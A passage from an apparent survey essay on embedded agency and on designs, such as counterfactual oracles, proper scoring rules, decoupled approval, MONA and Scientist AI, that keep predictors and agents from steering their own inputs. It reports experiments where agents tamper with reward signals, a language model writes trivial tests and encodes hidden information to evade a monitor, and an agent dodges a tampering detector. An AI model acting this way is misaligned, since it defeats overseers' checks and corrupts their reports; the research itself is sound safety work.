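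This dependence matters when an agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector receives $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator receives nothing. An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. An embedded agent that expects the copy to choose as it does compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibria that allow for such beliefs, and prove that their agents converge to approximate versions of one of these kinds.

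This inference is useful here because the same program produces both the agent's choice and the copy's. The same kind of inference was a delusion in Ortega and colleagues' two-box example, where the model's choice had no connection with the prize.

Evidential reasoning can still make an embedded agent choose badly when its output affects only what information it receives. In an example that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a homeowner may have termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner will refuse. An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because paying then proves that the house has no termites. If one house in a hundred has termites, the policy of paying costs $10,990 on average and the policy of refusing costs $10,000,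 because paying doesn't change whether the house has termites.

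## The case for analysing system and environment as one

Even theories in which the environment depends on the policy usually start by separating the agent from the environment. A more radical view is that we should study the loop the two form, and that the agent makes sense only as part of it. Some who hold this view mean that nobody can work out a system's behaviour by looking at the system alone. Others go further and deny that input and output are separate.

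### The child and the candle

John Dewey made the stronger claim in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896). Psychologists of his time described behaviour as a chain of reflexes, each running from a stimulus through the brain to a response. In their standard example, a child sees a candle and reaches for it, then feels the burn and pulls their hand away.

Dewey objected that the first link in this chain is already an action. The child is looking, and movements of the head and eyes shape what the child sees. Looking guides the reach, and the reach keeps the eyes on the candle. The burn then changes what the child sees from a bright light to a light that hurts to touch. Dewey concluded that the process is "a circuit, not an arc", and that stimulus and response are roles that events play in it. A child who has found that bright lights are sometimes fun and sometimes painful doesn't know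 whether to reach until they know which sort of light this is, so identifying the stimulus and choosing the response are one problem.

Dewey also points out that a loud noise is a different experience for someone reading a book than for someone keeping watch alone at night. Modular analysis can handle this example, because a policy can give different outputs for the same xₜ after different histories. Dewey's further claim, that a person's activity helps determine what the stimulus is, concerns the noise as a conscious experience, not as a physical event. A search assistant's inputs are physical events, and a web page arrives as the same text whatever the assistant was doing before.

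Dewey also allowed that we can treat stimulus and response as separate acts once a habit or instinct is settled, as when the touch of eggs makes a hen sit. He objected to psychologists assuming the same separation while the habit or instinct is still forming. Defenders of modular analysis make a similar distinction between a frozen policy and one still in training.

### Hurley's two claims

A century later, the philosopher Susan Hurley attacked the "input-output picture" of the mind in *Consciousness in Action* (1998). In this picture, perception is input from the world, action is output to the world, and thought connects them. According to Fernández's 2002 review of the book, Hurley traces the picture to a confusion between two levels of description. Perception and action belong to the personal level, where we describe what someone sees, wants and does. Input and output belong to the subpersonal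 level, which covers the underlying causal machinery, such as nerve signals.

Hurley claims that causation is circular at the subpersonal level, with outputs affecting inputs just as inputs affect outputs. At the personal level, she claims that perception and action are mutually dependent, so that nothing could perceive without the capacity to act, or act without the capacity to perceive.

*Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* reviews Hurley's evidence that experience depends on the relation between input and output. For example, a person who tries to move a paralysed eye can see the scene move even though the input to the eye is unchanged. One explanation is that the brain uses a copy of its command to the eye muscles to predict what the eye will see. Ian Waterman, who lost the sensory feedback from his body, regained intentional control of his movements by using vision in place of that feedback.

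Circular causation does not by itself establish mutual dependence. A thermostat and a room continually affect each other, but the thermostat neither perceives nor acts in Hurley's sense. Two things can also influence each other and still be separable. Foxes and rabbits affect each other's numbers, but foxes could exist without rabbits. Hurley herself warned against assuming that features of the causal mechanisms are also features of the mental life they support.

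Hurley's argument for mutual dependence instead starts from Kant's idea that a conscious perceiver has a single perspective on the world. She argues that a perception belongs to my perspective only if I can use it to form intentions. For example, if I see a cake on the table, I can intend to eat it. People with blindsight can correctly guess the shape of an object while reporting no visual experience of it, but an experimenter has to prompt them to guess. On Hurley's account, they lack the experience because they can't use the information in their own intentions.

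Circular causation helps explain how creatures acquire this ability. Hurley's model begins with a feedback loop like a thermostat's, then adds the abilities to predict the loop's inputs, imitate, hold back an action, and imagine inputs that have not occurred. These additions gradually loosen the link between seeing and acting. A chimpanzee called Sheba kept pointing to the larger dish of sweets even though that dish went to another chimpanzee. When numerals replaced the sweets, she immediately pointed to the smaller number and got the larger amount.

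Circular causation contradicts only one of the four claims about independence, the claim of no feedback, so the product formula can still hold. Mutual dependence would mean that studying only a system's inputs could never show that it perceives. But a tester could still measure the system's interface, because that doesn't require deciding whether the system perceives anything.

### Vertical and horizontal modules

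Hurley's criticism still allows modules of a different kind. *Perception and Action* (Hurley, 2001) contrasts vertical modules, which are separate stages for perception, thought and action, with horizontal ones. Each horizontal module handles a single task and runs from sensing to acting and back through the environment.

A robot vacuum cleaner with vertical modules would have one program that maps the room, another that plans a route and a third that drives the wheels. With horizontal modules, it would have one program that avoids obstacles, another that follows walls and a third that finds the charger, and each would do its own sensing and steering. An engineer could still study the horizontal modules one at a time, but each one includes part of the environment, so testing the wall-following module requires a wall.

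### Two coupled equations

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, gives the idea a mathematical setting. He models agent and environment as two coupled dynamical systems that are jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. A dynamical system is a set of variables with a rule for how they change. If r is the internal state of the system and s is the state of the environment, a coupled pair has the form

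dr/dt = f(r, x) and ds/dt = g(s, y),

where the input x depends on s and the output y depends on r.

For example, suppose a room loses heat at a constant rate. Let y be the heater's power above the level that balances this loss, and let x be how many degrees too warm the room is. The controller changes the power at the rate dr/dt = −x, with y = r. The temperature changes at the rate ds/dt = y, with x = s. Neither the controller nor the room oscillates when its input is held constant. If we hold the room one degree too warm, the controller lowers the power at a steady rate, and if we hold the power one unit too high, the room warms at a steady rate.

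Connecting the room and the controller gives d²s/dt² = −s. A room that starts one degree too warm, with the power at the balancing level, then follows s = cos t, so its temperature swings between one degree above the target and one below it forever. This oscillation is a property of the pair, because the same controller behaves differently in a draughty room that loses more heat when it is warmer. There, ds/dt = y − 0.2s, and the swings shrink by nearly half in each cycle.

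Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues (2013), in *The situated HKB model*, made a similar comparison with a simulated robot that moves towards the source of a stimulus, such as a light. Two coupled oscillators control its motors, and the difference φ between their phases follows

dφ/dt = 1 + x − 5 sin φ − 2 sin 2φ.

The input x is the rate at which the stimulus changes, multiplied by the sensor's sensitivity. The value of φ sets the speed of each motor, and the robot's movement changes x. The researchers compared this robot with a controller that received no input and another that received input recorded from a robot in the loop. They report that the loop changed the controller's behaviour in ways that nobody could deduce from the isolated controller, and that only the robot in the loop showed the internal pattern that accompanied its behaviour.

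A deterministic controller that starts in the same state and receives the same recorded input must follow the same path, so any difference has to come from another starting state or a disturbance. If someone nudges up the heater's power in the draughty room, the room warms, the controller compensates, and the effect of the nudge dies away. If the controller is receiving a recording of the temperature instead, its input doesn't reflect the extra warmth, so the power stays too high indefinitely.

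A loop can also help a simple system behave well. *The dynamics of perception and action* uses coupled equations to explain how people bounce a ball on a racquet or brake a vehicle. Simple control laws interacting with a structured environment produce the stable behaviour, so a researcher need not look for a plan inside the person that is as elaborate as the behaviour.

### What a Markov blanket asserts

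Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action are two ways to reduce the difference between predicted and actual inputs. If you expect to see the kettle on the stove and it isn't there, you can revise your expectation or put the kettle there. The free energy principle is the more general and more controversial claim that any system with a certain kind of statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, behaves as if its internal states were inferring the state of the environment.

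The principle divides the world into internal states r, external states s, sensory states x and active states y. Its proponents explain in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) which influences are absent. Internal and external states don't affect each other directly, external states don't directly affect active ones, and internal states don't directly affect sensory ones. The Markov blanket condition is a statement about probabilities at a single moment:

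Pr(r, s | x, y) = Pr(r | x, y) × Pr(s | x, y).

Once we know the state of the boundary, learning what is inside tells us nothing more about what is outside.

*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano et al., 2020) points out that this condition rules out ordinary memory. Suppose a robot puts a key in the left or right drawer at random and remembers which. An hour later, it faces a blank wall with its motors off. The current x and y contain no information about which drawer holds the key, but the robot's memory still matches the key's position. The inside and outside therefore share one bit of information that the boundary doesn't account for, even though the robot affected the drawer only through its motors.

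Robot and room can still be analysed separately, because r and s become independent again if we condition on the whole history of x and y, which includes the arm movement. The derivation of the product formula uses this history, so modular analysis doesn't need a Markov blanket at each moment.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied how often the condition holds in linear systems with random noise and weak coupling. They calculated a number that is zero exactly when the blanket exists. With one variable of each kind, it is approximately

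−(c_sx c_rx + c_sy c_ry) / 4σ²,

where c_sx is the strength of the effect of x on s, the other coefficients follow the same pattern, and σ² measures the noise. The number is usually nonzero when a boundary variable affects both sides. For example, a motor command may move an arm and also return to the brain as a copy. If brain and arm respond gradually, both retain traces of earlier commands that the current command doesn't reveal. When both effects have strength one and there are no other links, r and s have a correlation of 0.2 even after we take the current y into account.

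Cycles of influence generally add more dependence as the coupling gets stronger. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that a sensorimotor loop has an exact Markov blanket only for particular combinations of parameters. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) had already shown that, of two versions of the blanket condition in the literature, neither implies the other. A boundary through which all influence passes therefore doesn't guarantee conditional independence, or vice versa.

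Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, defends the principle by arguing that essentially all systems with very many dimensions have Markov blankets "in the appropriate sense", which allows "soft blankets" that do not seal the system off completely. This makes the principle apply more widely but weakens its condition. A soft blanket could let through just one bit, a tiny share of the information in a robot and a room, and that bit would still matter if it concerned a key the robot needs.

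Rosas and colleagues propose a different boundary, the causal blanket, which describes how each side affects the other's next step. They group together all histories of the system that lead to the same predictions about the environment, and do the same for histories of the environment. The blanket records only which group each history belongs to. Every pair of processes has a causal blanket, but it may not explain all the dependence between them. The amount left over is

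I(next state of system ; next state of environment | both histories).

If two dials jump to the same random digit at every step, their histories don't help predict their next positions, but those positions share log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Rosas and colleagues argue that a pair with a lot of dependence left over after accounting for the two histories is poorly described as two parts in a loop. But that dependence may come from measuring too rarely. For example, photographs of two dancers taken once a minute show them changing position together but miss the steps by which each responds to the other.

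### Language models whose loop is closing

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) applies active inference to large language models. Training a model to predict text resembles perception, and its outputs resemble actions, because people publish its text, carry out its plans and pass its answers to other software. The paper argues that models lacked a fast connection from the effects of their outputs back to learning. At the time, developers trained a new generation about once a year, and those effects mostly didn't reach the next base model's training.

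They describe three ways for the loop to close, from loosest to tightest. Developers could train the next model on text that includes the last one's published outputs, fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or update it continuously as it works. As the loop tightens, they expect models to become more like agents, to change the world to fit their predictions, and to become more aware of themselves. They compare a passive model to a person who sees the world only through the feed from dozens of security cameras. This person could quickly find themselves on the screens by waving a hand.

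Filan objected in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) that the loop is already closed, because each word a model generates becomes part of its input for the next word. Kulveit agreed that this closes the loop during a conversation. But the conversation doesn't change the model's weights, and the model learned most of what it knows without a loop. He suspects that a model trained this way later has trouble learning cause and effect properly.

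Developers have since included more of the feedback from a system's outputs to its inputs in training. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes agents that learn by reinforcement from the results of long sequences of tool use. If these agents become better at pursuing goals, this won't confirm active inference, because reinforcement learning rewards successful action directly.

The prediction that a pure predictor will develop a drive to change the world is harder to support. Ordinary pretraining measures errors on a fixed collection of text, so it does not reward the model for making future text easier to predict. If the model's outputs enter the next training set, the web may come to match its predictions, but this can happen without any drive. Retraining likewise moves a forecast towards a stable value without rewarding any steering of the outcome. Kulveit also notes that animals have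 fixed expectations, such as a normal body temperature, which act as goals. A model that has only been pretrained has no real equivalent, although later training may fix some of its beliefs in a similar way.

### Where control sits in an agent

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* examines a boundary inside an AI product, between the trained model and the runtime around it. In a brain, the parts that make predictions are closely connected to those that move muscles and store memories. In a typical language-model agent, the runtime controls which tools are available, what to store, and when to retry or stop. The model receives information about this only through text or other symbols from the runtime.

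This separation has practical benefits. Human writing records solutions that an agent would otherwise have to discover by extensive trial and error, so the model begins with useful knowledge. Developers can also log its actions, block a tool or run its code in isolation without retraining the model. But anything the model and runtime need to share, such as the model's confidence, must fit into the messages between them. A small change to the format of a prompt or a stored memory can make the same model reliable or unstable. A poor runtime can also hide an ability, which then appears suddenly when someone fixes the runtime.

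The runtime is part of the model's environment. Changing it alters E but not S, so this sensitivity is compatible with the product formula. But a laboratory that tests a model in one runtime samples only the inputs that runtime produces, so it may learn little about how the model will behave in another.

Developers can make the boundary stronger or weaker. At one extreme, people keep the power to act and use the model only for services such as planning and checking. At the other, developers train the model to handle memory, stopping and recovery itself. Such an integrated agent should cope better with disturbances, but it is currently harder to build. It is also harder to audit, because fewer of its decisions pass through a channel that developers can inspect. The paper predicts that agents will gradually become more integrated as developers train models to do work that the runtime used to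 do. Training a model in its runtime also makes S depend on that part of E, so claim (4) fails at this boundary.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* considers how a model interacts with other agents and with software. When one agent assigns part of a task to another, it sets the second agent's goal. Together they have some freedom to choose goals, even if each alone can choose only how to reach the goal it was given. The longer the chain of delegation, the less the user's original request constrains each step. An agent's behaviour also depends on what its software allows. In a simulated workplace, an agent that couldn't find a particular user gave another user that person's name, a shortcut that was possible only because the software let it rename people. More ambitiously, the paper suggests that interaction could give rise to causal reasoning and self-monitoring. This suggestion rests mainly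 on analogies with psychology and neuroscience, and the paper's authors say that neither ability would appear automatically.

### The modular reply

A defender of modular analysis can reply that a coupled model still needs equations for its parts. We found the heater's oscillation by substituting the controller's equation into the room's. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* itself says that researchers must understand each component both on its own and through its contribution to the whole.

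Beer's work also supports this reply. He says in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems* that the proper unit of analysis is the entire system of brain, body and environment. Yet his 2003 study, *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception*, also analyses the parts. It examines a simulated agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds, and covers the whole coupled system, the interaction between agent and environment, and the properties of the agent's artificial neurons. Zednik (2011) uses this study to challenge the received view that dynamical models explain behaviour by general laws rather than by mechanisms made of parts.

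The reply holds only if f and g stay the same when the parts are connected, so training and copies of the system cause the same problem for it as for the product formula.

Even when f and g are fixed, studying the whole loop may be easier. An engineer can measure the heater's oscillation with a thermometer and a clock, without knowing either equation. Likewise, a researcher can count how often a search assistant retrieves its own text, even though nobody has an equation for how the web responds to the assistant. But such a measurement applies only to the model and product it was made on, so the researcher would have to repeat it for every pairing.

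## Making inputs independent by design

When a system's inputs aren't already independent of its outputs, designers can try to make them so. Most designs prevent an output's effects on the world from influencing the system's reward, so that training doesn't favour outputs for their effects. Designers rarely try to prevent the effects themselves, because an answer that changes nothing is of little use.

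### Why rewarding accuracy can reward steering

Suppose a forecaster announces the chance y that a bank will suffer a run. The outcome x is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster says nothing or announces a figure below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.3. If the figure is 0.5 or higher, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 0.99.

Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.99 would both be accurate once announced. But even a perfectly accurate forecast p of a yes-or-no event has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), because the event is uncertain. That error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for a forecast of 0.3 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for a forecast of 0.99. A forecaster who wants the lowest error should therefore announce 0.99, which makes the run almost certain.

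Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so an honest report gets the best expected score as long as it doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this condition in 1956. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows with proofs and numerical examples that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world when their predictions affect the outcome.

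*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is generally inaccurate, like the optimal but biased forecast described earlier. For example, suppose the chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.5y, where y is the announced probability. The only accurate forecast is 0.4, which has an expected squared error of 0.24. Announcing 0 lowers the chance of a run to 0.2 and the expected error to 0.20, so the forecaster scores better by announcing that there is no risk, even though there is.

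### Learners that change their own inputs

An incentive exists in these examples, but a learning algorithm may never discover it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when algorithms do discover such incentives. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. If the algorithm receives only the immediate result of each recommendation, it may never discover the second method.

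Krueger and colleagues built two small tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its variance at the next step. So the learner can accept a larger error now to make its next task easier.

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

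| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | ½ |
| Defected | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the algorithm to maximise only the present reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. An agent that cooperates is giving up present reward to improve its own future inputs.

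Simple learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. The rewards and the error measure hadn't changed, so the training method alone caused the change in behaviour.

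One of the two causes Krueger and colleagues identified is that the outer process evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner one, so it can favour a learner that gives up reward now for more later. When they replaced population-based training with another outer process that added up rewards over a set period, cooperation appeared again, but only if the period was longer than one step.

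The other cause is correlation, which needs no outer process. The researchers ran Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action, and again counted only the present reward. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated. An agent that tends to repeat its last move usually defects after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Its records therefore make cooperation look better than it is, because they reflect Pr(x | y) when the agent needs Pr(x | do(y)). The failure occurred only from a particular starting point. Without that starting point, the agent always learned to defect.

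One attempted remedy is context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits the next one. Cooperation fell nearly to the level of simple learners, but it still reached up to 20 per cent with ten learners and replacement at every step. In the Q-learning test, no agent still cooperated most of the time.

Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation. A recommender chose among ten types of article for ten types of user. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Some drift was therefore built in, and the experiment tested whether the training method would increase it. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience usually shrank to a single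 type of user within a few hundred steps. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable learners can exploit the chance to change their users. The researchers think context swapping failed because the copies of the environment diverged, so that the best recommendations differed between them.

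Later experiments found learners exploiting their influence in more complex settings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes agents trained to collect apples in a simulated 3D room. The distance between two blocks recorded each agent's reward, and ordinary agents learned to move the blocks instead of collecting apples. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, trained to write tests for a program and then write the program. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. In a second task, it reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for mentions of nationality, and it learned to use a code to hide the nationality in its notes.

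### Would a model trained on the past steer?

In all these experiments, the learner's outputs affected its inputs during training. A language model trained on a fixed collection of old text never influences that text. Researchers disagree about whether such a model would take its own influence into account when people use it to make forecasts.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that the training data don't determine whether a model will account for the effects of its own predictions. Training neither rewards nor penalises the model for doing so, because the data contain no cases where its predictions could have changed the outcome. But the data do include people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, and the model could learn to reason in the same way.

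In the bank example, one model might estimate the chance of a run if nobody announces a forecast. A second might output any forecast that comes true once announced, and a third might output the forecast with the lowest expected error. All three could fit past bank runs equally well, so a developer can't tell from the training error which one training has produced. After release, the first model's forecast is 0.3, the second's could be either of the forecasts that come true once announced, and the third's is 0.99.

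Hubinger and colleagues worry most about models of the third kind. Even without planning ahead, such a model favours stable, predictable outcomes, because these make each prediction more likely to be accurate. These outcomes may be terrible, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People might refuse to act on a forecast that looks bad, but the model would then favour forecasts that only look good. Even an obviously bad forecast can come true if each person gains by acting on it. For example, if a model predicts that a share price will fall, each holder does better by selling, which makes the price fall.

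Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, are more optimistic about predictors trained on fixed data in the right way. They point out that a model can forecast the effects of an output without choosing the output for those effects, and argue that systematic steering is unlikely to arise by chance if nothing in training rewards it. They don't extend this optimism to ordinary language models, which they think may acquire human goals by imitating human writing.

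There is little direct evidence. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to write as if from the present even when asked for text from the future. A related model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022. A model that treats future text as fiction isn't forecasting a world its answer could change. But these models are now old, and Hubinger and colleagues expected that training a model on dated text in chronological order could teach it to forecast the future.

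### Scoring only unread answers

A counterfactual oracle removes the incentive by giving rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe the procedure:

1. Someone asks the oracle about a measurable quantity x, and the oracle produces an answer y.
2. A random event E, called an erasure, happens with a small probability.
3. If E happens, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits for x and rewards the oracle with a proper score S(x, y).
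4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle receives nothing and is shut down, and only then do people read the answer.

The expected reward is Pr(E) × E[S(x, y) | E]. When the answer is erased, x can't depend on y, so the best answer is the average of x when nobody reads the answer, which is 0.3 in the bank example. An answer that would cause a run earns nothing extra, because the run could only happen when the oracle receives no reward. So claim (1), that outputs don't influence later inputs, holds in every episode that produces a reward, even though the oracle's answers affect the world in all the others.

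One drawback is that the oracle learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it takes about a hundred questions to obtain each training example. Another is that the oracle predicts what would happen if no one read its answer, while people may want to know what will happen once they have read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if its forecasts went unread, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. If a company would otherwise have earned 6, the network forecasts 6 and the company then earns 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

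For warnings, the counterfactual answer is often the useful one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acts on them. It also proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses to choose its answer. People can then read every answer, but the oracle's model must correctly represent what would happen if they didn't.

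The questions must also have answers that an automatic system can check during an erasure. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone must still carry out the treatment when the oracle's advice is hidden. The checking system must also be safe from manipulation.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This limits how much the oracle could manipulate readers through a message, but it doesn't remove the incentive to steer. In the bank example, suppose the only answers are "run" and "no run", and "run" causes the same panic as a high figure. Answering "run" would then be right 99 per cent of the time and answering "no run" 70 per cent, so the oracle would still have an incentive to answer "run". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design for questions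 whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

### Scoring forecasts that affect outcomes

If people must read the forecasts that earn rewards, designers can change the scoring rule instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general form for proper scores,

S(x, y) = g(y) + (x − y)g′(y),

where g is any strictly convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upwards. Let p(y) be the chance of the event after the forecaster announces y. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

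y − p(y) = p′(y) × g′(y) ÷ g″(y).

The left side is the forecast's error. It depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event, p′(y), and on a ratio that the designer controls. If g(y) = exp(ky), the ratio is 1/k, so a large k makes the error small. In the example where the chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.5y, the forecast that scores best when k = 50 is 0.42, and the true chance is then 0.41. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that matches the chance it produces, if the event has only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

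Such rules can be impractical. With k = 50, the reward for a correct forecast is about 5 × 10²¹ times as large when the event is certain as when it is impossible, so errors at low probabilities hardly matter.

When two forecasts would both come true, the scoring rule also determines which one the forecaster prefers. With exp(ky), the forecaster still prefers to cause the bank run, because a higher accurate forecast scores better. With exp(−ky), which is equally proper, it prefers 0.3. The designer can therefore reward the safe forecast more, but must decide in advance which outcome is better. Hubinger and colleagues object that a system rewarded for producing desirable outcomes is essentially an agent, not a predictor.

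Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, one for each action a decision maker might take. Suppose a central bank asks for the chance of a bank run with and without a deposit guarantee, and always chooses the action with the lower forecast. A forecaster could then exaggerate the danger of one action, and the claim would never be tested because the bank wouldn't take that action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 2011 result that a decision maker can obtain accurate conditional forecasts by choosing at random, giving every action some chance of being taken. But the decision maker would then sometimes take an action that everyone expects to be harmful.

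*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes zero-sum competition instead, in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss. If steering the central bank towards a more predictable outcome improves both forecasters' accuracy equally, neither gains. This works less reliably if one forecaster knows more than the other, because the better-informed one may gain by steering towards questions where its knowledge is an advantage.

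### Decoupled approval

Scoring rules apply to forecasts, but most agents also take actions that may interfere with their own rewards. Decoupled approval separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, Uesato and colleagues draw two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out the first, y, and a supervisor rates the second, y′, on how desirable it is, including its long-term consequences. The algorithm then adjusts the probability of y′ based on the rating.

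Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering also adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose a decoupled agent chooses each action half the time. Tampering then adds 10 to half of the ratings for each action, so the average rating is 6 for working and 5 for tampering, and the agent learns to work.

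The general proof has the same structure. Let A(y′) be the true rating and c(y) the amount that the action taken adds to it. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, change its parameters in proportion to the rating times the gradient of log π(y′), where π(y′) is the probability of the rated action. Because y and y′ are independent, the average update is

E[(A(y′) + c(y)) ∇log π(y′)] = E[A(y′) ∇log π(y′)] + E[c(y)] × E[∇log π(y′)].

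The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to one. The agent's outputs still influence its inputs, but on average this influence doesn't change what it learns.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. It doesn't cover an agent that persuades the supervisor to prefer a particular action, or one that replaces every rating with the same number. No algorithm could recover the supervisor's opinion from those identical ratings.

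Uesato and colleagues tested the method in the room with apples and movable blocks. These are the results after training:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
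| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is a baseline, because an agent with secure feedback has no reason to tamper but may still knock the blocks by accident. Decoupled policy gradients reached the same rate. Most of the improvement came from approval, which made agents consider only the rating of their current action. These agents tampered when they came across a block but didn't seek one out.

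The tampering detector caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent that it hadn't seen in training, but an agent trained against it escaped detection by learning to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. With decoupled approval, nobody needs to recognise tampering. But the experiment used a nearly ideal supervisor, a network that had learned the value of each action from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge long-term consequences without that help.

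### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses yₜ to maximise the present reward plus all expected later rewards, so it can teach an agent to prepare an opportunity now and exploit it later. Their method, MONA, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

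- ordinary: yₜ maximises rₜ + E[rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …]
- MONA: yₜ maximises rₜ + aₜ, where aₜ is the overseer's approval.

The overseer may think far ahead, and may use research projects or prediction markets to judge an action, but must not wait to see what the action causes. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval but not any later state or reward.

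In the programming task, MONA appeared to do worse than ordinary training because its own tests were harder to pass, but its programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests. The method also worked in a simulated grid where an agent could block a camera and then claim the same reward twice. Approval helped even when it was noisy. But when the overseer based approval on observed outcomes, agents again learned multi-step exploits, although they still maximised only the present reward.

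MONA doesn't prevent an agent from gaining approval dishonestly in a single step, for instance by flattering the overseer. It can also keep the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't understand. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. Because it can rule out good strategies, they didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

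### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, aims to train a predictor that does not favor predictions for their effects. In the July 2026 version, the predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each statement given a prior and a fixed set of data. The developer may not reward, rank or select predictors based on the observed or expected effects of using them. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training.

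To prepare the data, a program would convert most text into records of who said what, such as "the author wrote that the bank is safe", and leave the predictor to estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to make the predictor explain human goals and lies rather than imitate them. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation may be why some current models break safety rules to protect other AI systems.

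Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the predictor can forecast what will happen after people see its answer. It treats its own announcement as an intervention, and an announced forecast y should satisfy

y = Pr(run | do(announce y)).

In the bank example, both 0.3 and 0.99 satisfy this equation. A surrounding program called the scaffold, rather than the predictor, chooses between them by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower chance of harm. Sometimes no forecast satisfies the equation, as in the earlier example where the outcome is 1 for forecasts up to ½ and 0 for higher ones. The scaffold can then announce the forecast that comes closest to satisfying it.

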